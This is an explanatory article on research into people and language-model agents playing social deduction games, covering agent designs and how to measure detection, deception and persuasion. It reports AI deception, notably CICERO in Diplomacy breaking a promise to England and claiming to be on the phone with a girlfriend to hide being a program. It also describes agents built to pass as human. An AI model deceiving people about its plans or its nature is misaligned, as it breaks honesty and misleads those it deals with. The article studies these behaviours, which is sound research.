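# People and language models playing social deduction games together

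## Social deduction games with human and AI players

In a social deduction game, players hold secret roles on opposing teams and try to work out one another's roles, mostly by talking. Mafia, its variant Werewolf and the board game Avalon are among the best known. In all of them, a small team (the informed minority) knows its own members and tries to stay hidden until it has won, while a larger team does not know who is who. West and Fendt (2025) note in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* that the genre has no settled definition. They propose four conditions: there are at least two teams, the make-up of the teams is not common knowledge, at least one player has a reason to find it out, and players' actions in the game give signals about their team.

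In recent years, researchers have begun to have language models play social deduction games with people. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A game with at least one human player and at least one language model player is called a mixed game. Researchers use mixed games to study how well people spot the machine and whether it deceives and persuades them better than another person would. They also hope the findings will apply to manipulation outside games.

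### Mafia and Werewolf

Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student in Moscow, created Mafia in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin added the werewolf theme in 1997. The rules are the same under either name. At night the werewolves secretly agree on a player to kill. During the day all the survivors talk and then vote one player out. The villagers win when they have voted out every werewolf, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number or, in some versions, outnumber them. Many groups add special roles, such as a seer, who learns one player's team each night.

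Suppose seven people play, and two of them, Owen and Ruth, are werewolves. On the first night they kill Lena, and in the morning the moderator announces her death. The six remaining players argue about who the werewolves are. Owen falsely claims to be a villager and says Tomas has been oddly careful with his words. Priya answers that Owen was very quick to accuse somebody. Nadia and Karim side with Owen, Ruth goes along without saying much, and the group votes out Tomas, a villager, by four votes to two. That leaves three villagers and two werewolves. The werewolves kill Priya that night and win, because they now equal the villagers in number.

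In the basic game, only the werewolves start with private information. Villagers have almost no facts to work with, so no villager's opinion carries special weight, and players must rely on how they interpret each other's words and votes.

### Avalon

Avalon, which Don Eskridge published in 2012, eliminates no players and gives them firmer evidence. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version, in which three players are Good, two are Evil, and the Evil players know each other. In each of up to five rounds, one player proposes a party of two or three to go on a quest, and all five vote on the proposal openly and simultaneously. If a majority approves, the party members secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, but Evil players may choose either, and a single failure makes the quest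 fail. The players learn how many failures there were but not who chose them. Good wins after three successful quests, and Evil wins after three failed quests or five rejected proposals in a row.

Suppose Hana, who is Good, proposes a quest with herself and Jonas, who is Evil. Three of the five players approve, and the quest comes back with one failure. This reduces the possible pairs of Evil players from ten to seven, the pairs that include Hana or Jonas. Hana knows she is Good, so she also knows Jonas caused the failure. But when she accuses him, he accuses her just as confidently, and the other three players have to decide whom to believe.

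Most versions add Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil, and the Assassin, an Evil player who gets one guess at Merlin's identity if Good has won. If the guess is right, Evil wins instead. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without seeming to know anything. In West and Fendt's example, a player who hates a proposed party says he is not sure what he thinks of it. Some researchers leave Merlin out, as Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) do in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, which uses a version with four Good players and two Evil ones. Without Merlin, Good players have much less reason to hide what they think, so a result from one version may not hold for the other.

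### How a program plays a seat

Programs played social deduction games before they could hold a conversation. DeepRole, an Avalon-playing program that Serrino and colleagues built in 2019, learned by playing against itself and then played with people on a public website, but it sent no messages and ignored the ones people typed. Programs have also played Werewolf against each other in the AIWolf contests, which began in 2014, using a simplified artificial language in one division and ordinary Japanese or English in another. In *AIWolfDial 2023*, Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023) still thought it would be difficult to build an agent that lies. The contest's current rules also allow human players.

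A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs a program to turn the state of the game into text and turn the model's output into messages and votes. The program and the model together make up the language-model agent. *AvalonBench* (2023) provides a game engine for Avalon that records every action, along with sample agents that prompt a model at each phase.

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) presents an agent that plays Mafia and includes examples of its prompts. The program gives the model the rules, the agent's name and secret role, all messages so far with their times, and the current time, then prompts it to reply either "wait" or "send". After "wait", the program repeats this step with the updated record. After "send", it prompts the model for one short, casual sentence in the other players' style, and delays that sentence by about one second per word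 to match the time a person would need to type it. With *n* active players, the program prompts an agent that has written less than 1/*n* of the messages to speak up, and one that has written more to listen. The sample prompts assign the role of mafia and state the mafia's goal, but they don't tell the model to lie or, apart from the request to match the others' style, to pass as human.

Other agents divide the work differently. ChatWolf, an entry in the 2023 AIWolf contest, used one model for talking and another for voting, and gave both the latest 15 messages, the agent's role and the result of the previous vote. By the second morning, the prompt may no longer have included what a player claimed on the first. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes DoppelBot, a game for school pupils. In DoppelBot, one call to the model decides whether to answer,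 a second writes a plain answer, and a third rewrites it in the style of a particular pupil, based on that pupil's earlier messages.

Rahimirad and colleagues moved the reasoning about roles out of the language model, because models can be bad at it. In one test they give, two of five players are Evil, a party of two fails, and then a party of two other players fails. Each party must contain one Evil player, so the fifth player is Good. Two smaller variants of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did not reach this conclusion. In the researchers' agent, GRAIL, a separate statistical model uses the votes and quest results to estimate how likely each player is to be Evil, under the constraint that exactly two are. The language model reads the chat and returns only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The program converts that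 verdict into a starting probability slightly above 0.5, slightly below it or exactly 0.5, and any shift from 0.5 gets larger as the game goes on. The agent then votes by a fixed rule, approving a party only if every member is more likely Good than Evil, and the language model words the message.

Whether an AI player wins or gets caught depends on both the language model and the program that runs it. With a different program, the same model might type too fast, forget the first day of the game, or vote against its own arguments.

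### Two secrets

Tomas, the villager voted out in the seven-player Werewolf game described earlier, could have been a language-model agent. All of the agent's messages would have been true, including its claim to be a villager, and it would have voted for Owen, a human werewolf who lied about his role from the start. If "oddly careful" was Owen's polite way of saying that Tomas wrote like a chatbot, his remark would also have been accurate. Nadia and Karim, who voted against Tomas because of that remark, would have correctly identified the AI player but lost the game by voting it out.

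An AI player may thus be hiding both its role and the fact that it is an AI, and discovering one does not reveal the other. Machine detection means judging which players are AI, whatever their role, while role detection means judging which players belong to the informed minority, whether human or AI. Nadia and Karim succeeded at machine detection but failed at role detection. Priya voted for Owen and may well have mistaken Tomas for a person. If so, she succeeded at role detection but failed at machine detection.

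When the agent is a werewolf, a player may vote against it after catching it in a lie or merely because they disliked its writing. Both votes look the same in the game record, so researchers who want to tell them apart have to ask players who they thought the AI was, as Eckhaus and colleagues did after every game.

Both secrets also appear in messages from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which nobody has a hidden role. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined transcripts from CICERO, a program that Meta built to play the game. CICERO hid a plan from England when, playing France, it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England to defend it there. It hid that it was a program when a human player asked where it had been during ten minutes of downtime and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

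Park and colleagues count both the promise to England and the remark about a girlfriend as deception, which they define as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. This definition doesn't require deciding whether a program has intentions. The promise fits it well. The remark about a girlfriend is more doubtful because it may only imitate how people excuse a late reply, though anyone who believed it was just as wrong about who was playing.

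### Who sits at the table

Eckhaus and colleagues put one AI agent among human players in each of 21 games of Mafia, with 7 to 12 players per game. People do most of the talking in these games, and researchers can compare the agent with people who played the same game. The design is inefficient, however, because each game requires at least six people and yields one observation of the agent.

Putting one person among agents is much easier because nobody has to bring a group together. West and Fendt had 30 students play three games of Avalon each against bots that took their moves from DeepRole and their remarks from about 100 templates. The bots could not read what the students wrote, so the students could not persuade them. Several students said that it felt more like a logic puzzle than a social game, and 77 per cent of the students asked for games with several people and a mix of humans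 and bots. For *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), 160 people played seven-player Werewolf, either alone with six agents or in a group of six people with an agent or another person in the seventh seat. The games with a person in that seat are an all-human control under the same rules.

People and agents can also play in the same game as both teammates and opponents. Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL with novice human players in this arrangement. GRAIL plays only for Good and never has to lie, so the games can test whether a machine helps people find liars and wins their trust in doing so, but not whether it lies well.

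In some games, the only goal is to find the AI. In DoppelBot, three to five pupils chat under code names with an equal number of AI doubles, each of which claims to be one of the pupils. Every 100 seconds, the pupils vote on whom to remove. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses two people and one chatbot, and the people have to find each other. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), the AI participants also act as judges. Being a machine is the secret role in all of these games, so they isolate machine detection better than other social deduction games, but they don't show how well a machine plays a werewolf.

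### What the human players know

Play is disclosed if the human players know beforehand that AI players will take part, and undisclosed otherwise. Some disclosed games also identify the AI players. Eckhaus and colleagues told their players that one of them was an AI, but not which one. The people who played against DeepRole and those in the 2023 Werewolf experiment knew exactly which players were bots, so neither set of games can measure how well people detect AI players.

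Players behave differently depending on what they are told about the bot. Those who know a bot is playing will look for it, and may vote against a player for sounding like one, as Nadia and Karim did. Those who know which player it is can gang up on it or discount what it writes, so its win rate partly reflects how they treat it. Undisclosed play is closer to ordinary online chat, where few people are looking for a bot, but it raises an ethical problem because players cannot consent to something they have not been told about. Eckhaus and colleagues gave this as their reason for telling people in advance.

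### Why researchers want people at the table

Games between models need no volunteers or consent forms. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia among themselves, then asked GPT-4-Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. The study treated lower accuracy as a sign of better deception, and GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate on these games than on transcripts of 28 human games. This result is useful, but it measures only what GPT-4-Turbo can detect from a transcript. A person in the game can question a suspect, and can also fall for flattery or lose patience, so only games with people can show whether a model would mislead them. Such games are scarce. Serrino and colleagues simulated more than 20,000 games for each line-up of bots they tested, but collected 80 games with one DeepRole and four people.

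## How detection, deception and persuasion are measured

Games with people are scarce, so what researchers count in each one matters a lot. If 60 per cent of people identify an AI player, or if it wins 60 per cent of its games, the result may be good or bad depending on the rules, the other players and the number of games.

### Finding the machine

The simplest measure of machine detection is accuracy, the share of judgements that are correct. An accuracy of 60 per cent is only slightly better than guessing in a one-to-one chat where the partner is equally likely to be a person or a program, because guesses would be right half the time. It is much better than guessing when one of eight players is an AI, because each person has seven others to choose from and would guess correctly one time in seven.

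The share of correct answers that guessing would give is the chance rate. Chance-corrected accuracy puts games with different chance rates on one scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

chance-corrected accuracy = (observed accuracy − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

For the one-to-one chat, this gives (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. For the eight-player game, it gives (0.60 − 0.143) / 0.857 ≈ 0.53. If four of the eight players are AI and each person has to name one of them, guessing is right four times in seven, and the same 60 per cent gives only 0.07. The chance rate also changes during a game. In the eight-player game with one AI, once two people have left, each remaining person has only five others to choose from, so guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

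Accuracy misleads in a different way when players label everybody instead of naming one suspect. With one AI among eight players, a person who calls all seven others human is right 86 per cent of the time without finding the AI. Researchers therefore compute a hit rate, which is the share of AI players whom people call AI, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of human players whom people call AI. A person who calls all seven others AI scores 100 per cent on both, which means they found the AI but showed no ability to tell it from the humans.

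Suppose that over many games Nadia calls 80 per cent of the AI players AI, but also 60 per cent of the humans. Karim calls only 40 per cent of the AI players AI, and 10 per cent of the humans. Nadia finds twice as many machines, yet Karim is the better judge, because his two rates lie further apart. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, expresses this as d′ ("d-prime"):

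d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell machines from people. Nadia scores about 0.59 and Karim about 1.03. A person's general readiness to say "AI" is a separate quantity called response bias, and *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) also separates bias from ability in the Turing test. Bias matters in disclosed games because people who know that an AI is present may say "AI" more often about everyone without getting any better at finding it. *Represented but misread* (2026) used language models as judges and told them that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI, to shift their bias without changing their ability.

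A hit rate is close to useless without the false-alarm rate. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed agents into group chats. People called 32 per cent of the agents AI, but they also called 28 per cent of the humans AI, so the hit rate alone would overstate how well they could tell the two apart.

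### Hiding a role

For deception, the usual measure is how often the AI wins as a werewolf. Eckhaus and colleagues call winning a "proxy metric" for successful communication, but it is a rough one, partly because 50 per cent is the wrong baseline. In *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, Migdał (2010) calculated how often the mafia wins if every elimination is random, and his method can be applied to the seven-player game described earlier. After the first night, two werewolves and four villagers remain. Two times in three, a random vote removes a villager. The werewolves then kill another, equal the villagers in number and win. One time in three, the vote removes a werewolf. The other werewolf then kills a villager, and the remaining three villagers get one more vote, with a one in four chance of removing the werewolf. The villagers therefore win one game in twelve, and the werewolves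 win about 92 per cent. An AI werewolf whose team won 80 per cent of such games would seem skilled at deception, even though werewolves win more often than that against villagers who vote at random.

Small changes to the rules can greatly change this baseline. In Migdał's own version, which starts with a day phase and continues when the two sides are equal in number, two mafia members win 77 per cent of games with seven players and 55 per cent with eight.

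A win also counts for every member of the team. Suppose Ruth is an AI, the group votes her out on the first day, and Owen, her human partner, wins by persuading the other players without her help. The game record still credits Ruth with a win. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that a player may win despite poor decisions because of strong teammates, and that a werewolf may hide by echoing the villagers while contributing little.

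The opponents matter just as much. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a stripped-down Mafia in which a detective who knows the truth and a mafioso who denies it compete for one villager's vote. They model the mafia's chance of winning, *p*, as

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. Take a mafioso with *m* = 0.5 and a villager with *v* = 1. Against a weak detective (*d* = −0.5) the mafioso wins 73 per cent of games, and against a strong one (*d* = 1.5) only 27 per cent, with no change in how well it lies. Costa and Vicente could estimate the three skills separately because language models filled every seat and played 100 games in each of 140 line-ups. Nobody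 can ask that of human volunteers, so in mixed games the win rate remains a blend of everyone's skill.

The votes a player receives are a more direct measure of how well that player deceives others. Counting only the villagers' votes is best, since a werewolf may vote against a partner to look innocent. *The Traitors* (2025), a simulation with language models in every seat, uses a related measure, the share of innocent players' votes that go to any traitor. Suppose the traitors are Owen and Ruth, the share is 60 per cent, and all of those votes go to Owen. Ruth may have fooled everybody, or the villagers may have suspected both traitors but had only one vote each.

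Survival, the number of rounds a player lasts, is an even weaker measure. Werewolves do not die at night, so an AI tends to last longer as a werewolf than as a villager, whatever it says. An agent can also survive by saying almost nothing, and surviving longer does not always help it win. In *Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* (Kim, Seo and Kim, 2024), four models from 2023 played a spy who can win early by guessing a secret location. Against strong opponents, Llama 2 survived longest, but GPT-4 won most often.

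The cleanest option is to ask each villager privately, after the day's discussion, which two players are the werewolves. The answers don't affect the game, so villagers have no reason to disguise them. On the first day of the seven-player game, each villager has five others to choose from, and someone who picks two at random will name any given werewolf 40 per cent of the time. If villagers name the human werewolf 60 per cent of the time and the AI werewolf 45 per cent, the AI is hiding better, and villagers name it only slightly more often than they would by guessing. The AI may still not have deceived anyone, since villagers may fail to name a quiet werewolf because they have no evidence against it. To attribute this to a lie, researchers have to show that suspicion of the werewolf fell after it told the lie.

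### Changing minds

Persuasion is a change in what someone believes or does, so measuring it takes one observation before the message and one after. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for accusations in Werewolf. Before an accusation, a listener rates the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly villager) to +3 (strongly werewolf), and afterwards reports how far the accusation moved each rating. The listeners were language models, but researchers could ask people the same questions. The questions may affect the result, since someone who has just stated an opinion may stick to it. Yang and colleagues showed each model its earlier rating, and they warn of such an anchoring effect.

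Players may change their votes after a message for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose 40 per cent of listeners switch their vote to the player the AI accuses. If 30 per cent would have switched to that player anyway, because suspicion was already building, the accusation accounts for only 10 percentage points. An AI that always accused the player others already suspected most would therefore look very persuasive if researchers counted only vote changes.

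Counting adopted proposals can overstate persuasion unless researchers know what people had already planned to do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had Diplomacy players enter their intended moves before each round of negotiation. They counted a proposal as persuasion only if the move was not in the player's initial plan but appeared in the final orders. If an AI proposes ten moves and the other players carry out eight, six of which they had already planned, only two count as persuasion. By this measure, CICERO persuaded people less often than human players did, although it won 20 of the 24 games. The count is imprecise because a program identified the proposals in the chat. About a fifth of the cases it flagged were wrong, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones.

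It also matters whether people were right to be persuaded. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looks at cases where a person and an AI adviser disagree. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Suppose villagers switch to the AI's suspect 70 per cent of the time when the suspect is a werewolf, and 65 per cent when the suspect is innocent. The AI would be very persuasive, but the villagers would barely be able to tell its correct accusations from its wrong ones.

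Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. After the game, players score one another for persuasiveness or helpfulness, as people did for the agents of Rahimirad and colleagues. But players may rate winners generously or mark someone down for sounding like a machine, and they may not remember being persuaded by the best persuader. Counting persuasive-sounding messages is not a good substitute for ratings. *Werewolf Among Us* (2022) found that in human games of Werewolf, the persuasion strategies players used predicted their votes only slightly better than chance.

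### People in every seat

Suppose an AI werewolf wins 70 per cent of its games. To judge whether it lies better than a person, researchers need to know how often a person would win in the same seat. They can estimate this with an all-human control, which keeps the same rules, number of players, chat program and time limits but puts a person in the AI's place. A random-voting baseline is not a substitute, because real villagers talk, reason and make mistakes together. If people in that seat win 75 per cent of their games, the AI is probably no better at lying than they are, but if they win 50 per cent, it may well be better.

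The people in mixed games are a poorer comparison than players in all-human games, because the AI changes how everyone plays. Villagers busy hunting for a bot may overlook a human werewolf, who then seems a better liar than usual. Ideally, researchers tell players in both sets of games the same thing beforehand, for example that an AI may or may not take part. The all-human games then also provide a false-alarm rate for AI detection.

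In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers reported a human baseline and 305 did not. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, evaluators should report the number of people in the baseline, the uncertainty of their results, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Reporting the same three items would also be useful in studies of Mafia.

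### How much fifteen games can show

If a study runs 15 games with six human voters in each, its 90 votes are not independent, because the voters in each game read the same chat and listen to one another. If one voter makes a good case against the AI, the other five may follow her. In the extreme case where everyone copies the first accuser, the study has only 15 independent observations.

A standard correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of voters per game and *r* is the correlation between votes in the same game. With *k* = 6 and *r* = 0.5, the 90 votes carry about as much information as 26 independent ones. Yan and colleagues used standard errors that allow for similarities between people in the same group, while Rahimirad and colleagues merged three participants' votes on one type of agent into a single data point.

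Wins need no such correction if each game has different players, but there are few of them. If an AI wins 10 of 15 games, its observed win rate is 67 per cent, and its true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate the range. For an observed rate *p* in *n* games, its 95 per cent limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

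For 10 wins in 15 this gives about 42 to 85 per cent, which is compatible with an AI that loses more often than it wins and with one that wins a large majority of its games. For 4 wins in 15 it gives about 11 to 52 per cent. The ranges overlap even though the observed rates are 40 points apart. Overlap alone does not prove that two players are equally good, but the evidence of a difference here is also weak by an exact test. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 100. Narrowing the first range to roughly 10 points either side would take about 85 games.

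The simpler textbook formula does worse with so few games. If an AI won all 15, the formula would give a range from 100 to 100 per cent, as if the AI could never lose, whereas the Wilson interval would start at about 80 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are generally too narrow below a few hundred data points, and hardly any mixed-game study has that many games.

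### Matching measures to questions

How well people spot the machine is measured by chance-corrected accuracy when each player names one suspect, and by hits and false alarms when players label everybody. To judge whether machines deceive better than people, the best measure is how often villagers name an AI werewolf compared with a human werewolf in an all-human control, with win rates as supporting evidence. The best evidence of persuasion is a belief or plan that players recorded before a message and changed after it, again compared with what human speakers achieve. No game score can establish how far AI could manipulate people elsewhere. The most relevant scores are those that show people acting on an AI's false claims more often than on a person's, and how far even these apply outside games depends on how closely the game resembles the outside situation.

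## Can players in a group tell which of them is an AI?

In most of the group games studied, people identified the AI much more often than they would have by guessing. The clearest exception is 12 Mafia games with a larger model, where players did no better than guessing. Every model the researchers name dates from 2024 or 2025, and most were small even then. The results are therefore better evidence of how people look for an AI than of how hard the newest models are to detect.

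*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes a version of the Turing test in which one interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. Some models pass as human even in conversations of five or 15 minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*. In a group, by contrast, nobody questions the machine the whole time. Players can compare several people's messages and share their suspicions, but they may also be trying to win a game, and a quiet player can go unnoticed.

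### One agent in a game of Mafia

Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia agent has a scheduler, which decides when to write, and a generator, which writes the message. The scheduler's prompt depends on the agent's share of the messages so far. If seven players are active and the agent has written two of the nine messages, its share is 22 per cent. That is more than an equal share of 1/7, or 14 per cent, so the prompt includes an instruction to let others have their turn. This rule suits Mafia because groups were especially likely to vote out the person who had written the most that day.

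The generator's prompt bans commas and other punctuation, and the program cuts off every message at 25 tokens (word fragments). With the typing delay, the gaps between the agent's messages and those of other players closely resembled the gaps for people, but varied slightly less.

The agent's wording was less convincing. In one game, a player with the code name Morgan joked about being Morgan Stanley. The agent wrote that it was still thinking about "stanley being named first here" and, a few seconds later, that it was still figuring out what its thoughts were. Morgan pointed out that the game had only just started.

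Everybody knew beforehand that each game included exactly one AI, and after every game Eckhaus and colleagues asked each person which player it had been. The first version of their paper covered 21 games with 64 people and an agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They reported that "only" 59.6 per cent of the answers were correct and concluded that people struggle to detect the agent.

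People identified the AI about four times as often as they would have by guessing. The games had 7.86 players on average, so each person chose from just under seven others and would have guessed correctly about 14.6 per cent of the time. Their chance-corrected accuracy was 0.53. In a typical game of eight, about four of the seven people named the AI, compared with one if they had all guessed. Four in ten answers were still wrong, but a group vote would usually have identified the AI.

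This conclusion holds even with a large margin of error. People filled 144 seats in the 21 games, and those in the same game read the same chat, so their answers may be correlated. If we assume a correlation of 0.5, their answers carry about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the true rate could be between about 44 and 74 per cent. The low end is still three times the chance rate.

### The larger model

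The published version of the paper adds 12 games in which the same program ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model about nine times as large. In these games, 14.86 per cent of answers were correct, about what guessing would produce. Eckhaus and colleagues put the chance rate at 14.92 per cent, based on the average size of all 33 games. The 12 added games were slightly smaller, with 7.42 players on average, which raises the chance rate for them to about 15.6 per cent.

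A rate of 14.86 per cent fits 11 correct answers out of 74. If we assume the same correlation as before, the true rate could be from about 5 to 36 per cent. People may therefore have had some ability to spot the larger model, but they almost certainly spotted it less often than people spotted the smaller one.

Eckhaus and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being more humanlike. The 70B agent's messages were closer in length to people's, averaging 6.6 words, compared with 4.0 for people and 10.7 for the 8B agent. The smaller agent also repeated itself once per game on average, while the larger one never did. A player would have had a good chance of finding the 8B agent from message length alone, because its average message was longer than almost any human player's.

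The larger agent also gave people much less to read. It sent 64 messages in 12 games, or about five per game, compared with ten for the smaller agent. Based on average message lengths, that is roughly 35 words per game, against 107. Players had little to judge it by, since those 35 casual words were spread over several rounds of accusations. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may have used a quieter strategy, but the games were also shorter, and nobody has tested whether the model would still go undetected if it had to say more.

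The 12 later games also brought in 29 new players, and Eckhaus and colleagues do not report assigning people to the two models at random. Some of the gap may therefore come from who was playing. A cleaner test would assign the two agents to games at random, draw players from the same pool, and require both agents to write about the same amount.

Players also rated the agent from 1 to 5 for how human it seemed. The 8B agent averaged 2.63 and the 70B agent 4.34. These ratings add little to the detection results, because players gave them after learning which player was the AI. Someone who has just learned that the AI fooled them is likely to call it humanlike.

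### What a classifier could find

Eckhaus and colleagues also tested whether software could tell the agents' messages from people's. They used the BGE-M3 model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. They then fitted a linear classifier, which separates the two kinds of message using a weighted sum of those numbers. Its F1 score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.98 for the 8B agent and 0.99 for the 70B agent. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The researchers conclude that the messages differ objectively and that people often don't notice.

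The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Eckhaus and colleagues do not describe testing the classifier on messages left out of its fitting. BGE-M3 produces 1,024 numbers per message, and the 12 games with the 70B agent contain 1,035 messages. A linear classifier has a weight for each number, so it has almost as many weights as messages and can separate nearly any two groups of them, even if the labels are random.

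The researchers also used the same method to separate mafia messages from bystander messages, and day messages from night messages. All three scores were higher for the 70B games, which had less than half as many messages, as one would expect if the classifier memorised its data. The agent also wrote so few of the messages that labelling every message human would score about 0.97, if F1 treats human messages as the target. To show that the difference is real, researchers would have to fit the classifier on some games and test it on others.

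### Suspicion of being a bot and suspicion of being mafia

Players do not always act on a correct guess about who the AI is. Eckhaus and colleagues print an excerpt from a game in which the agent plays as Peyton. A player, Adrian, asks whether Peyton is a bot, and several others join in. Ari says Peyton probably is one, then asks whether Peyton is mafia. Ari treats these as separate questions, and only the second matters for winning.

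The agent wrote nothing for about 40 seconds. Once the conversation had moved on to a mistaken vote from earlier in the game, it insulted Adrian. Eckhaus and colleagues see this as an example of well-adapted timing. It may be, but one exchange is not enough to tell whether the scheduler reacted to the teasing or happened to choose "wait" several times in a row.

Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as the human players, both as mafia and as a bystander, and with both models. They show the win rates only in a chart, without exact figures, and there were too few games for a precise comparison. If the program assigned roles at random, the agent would have been mafia in only about nine of the 33 games. Had it won five of those nine, its true win rate could be anything from 27 to 81 per cent. The result rules out an agent that always ruins its team's chances, but the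 agent could still be considerably better or worse at the game than people are.

### Two people looking for each other

The aim of The Turing Game is to find the AI, whereas players in the Mafia games gained nothing by naming it. Lewandowski and colleagues opened the game to the public at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024 and reported the results in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume from Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Two people and one chatbot write to each other, using colours as names. Each person can accuse one of the other two at any time, and there is no time limit. The people win only if both accuse the chatbot, so each has a reason to convince the other that they are human.

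The researchers used three bots. They published an example prompt that describes James, a 23-year-old economics student from Manhattan who is curious and not very polite, and who uses slightly teenage language. The prompt also includes instructions to copy the length and style of the other players' messages and to reply only when a person would.

Each person has two players to choose from, so if both guessed at random, they would both be right one time in four. People won 76 per cent of the games that ended in a win or a loss, which gives a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.68. Individual players' accuracy must have been between 76 per cent, if the two people always made their mistakes in the same games, and 88 per cent, if they never did.

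The undecided games make this result less impressive. People won 48 per cent of all games and the bots won 15 per cent. A person gave up in another 25 per cent, and Lewandowski and colleagues do not explain the remaining 12 per cent. Some players may have given up because they were bored, others because they could not tell who was who. If every surrender counted as a loss, people would have won 54 per cent of the games with a reported outcome, for a corrected accuracy of 0.39. The researchers also don't give the number of games or name the models behind the bots, so it is impossible to calculate a margin of error or judge how strong the bots were.

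People's accuracy rose to about 80 per cent after two to three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages, and did not improve beyond that. Lewandowski and colleagues infer that time limits may force people to guess. However, the players chose when to accuse, so the long games may be the ones in which the chatbot was hardest to recognise. Only an experiment that assigned people different amounts of time could separate the two explanations.

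### Pupils and their doubles

Schumacher and colleagues ran their main study of DoppelBot at a summer camp, where groups of three pupils played against three AI doubles of themselves, all running on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

Each new message in the chat triggers the program's three steps of deciding, writing and restyling. If somebody has just accused a double of being an AI, the writing step might produce "No, I am the real Carlos", and the restyling step might turn that into "nah fam its me fr fr".

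Before each vote, all players answer an icebreaker question and then chat freely. They cannot see one another's screens or talk aloud. The group removes a player only if a majority votes for that player. The pupils cast 79.3 per cent of their votes for an AI on the first day and 86.7 per cent on the second.

These look like the best results in any of the games, but random guessing also does very well in this one. In the first round, three of the five players a pupil can vote for are AIs, so a random vote is right 60 per cent of the time. The corrected accuracies are 0.48 for the first day and 0.67 for the second. The chance rate changes with each elimination, falling to 50 per cent once the group has removed one AI and to 33 per cent after two. If the group removes a pupil first, it rises to 75 per cent for the two remaining pupils.

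A bigger problem is that each pupil can recognise one of the machines without any skill. As Schumacher and colleagues point out, if two players claim to be Carlos, the real Carlos knows that the other is an AI. A pupil who votes for their own double is always right, even if they cannot tell any other machine from a person. The other two pupils have to work out which Carlos is the AI, and a random guess between them is right half the time.

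Suppose that, in the first round, 59 per cent of votes went to the voter's own double and pupils cast the rest by tossing a coin between the two players who claimed another pupil's name. They would be right 79 per cent of the time. If 73 per cent of votes went to the voter's own double, they would match the second day's result. Pupils probably did not play this way, since three people who each vote for a different player never reach a majority, but the overall accuracy does not rule it out. Knowing how often pupils correctly voted against somebody else's double would settle the matter, but Schumacher and colleagues do not report it.

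Voting together also makes individual accuracy hard to judge. If Carlos says which player is the AI imitating him and the other two pupils believe him, all three votes are correct, although only Carlos identified the machine. The other two had to decide which Carlos to trust, and one good argument can persuade them both. Schumacher and colleagues warn that the majority rule may encourage pupils to follow the group.

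### Getting better with practice

The pupils got better at spotting the doubles on the second day, even though the doubles had become better imitators. That day, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the program gave this information to the doubles. Schumacher and colleagues compared each double's messages with its pupil's on four measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style, and all four rose. One pupil noticed that a double had copied the extra letters she put on the ends of words.

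Accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points anyway, but the evidence for a real improvement is modest. The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. They also fitted a statistical model to 215 votes, adjusting for differences between pupils, and estimated that pupils voted more accurately on the second day and in later rounds. But the model accounts for the number of players left and not for how many of them were machines, so it does not fully correct for the shifting chance rate.

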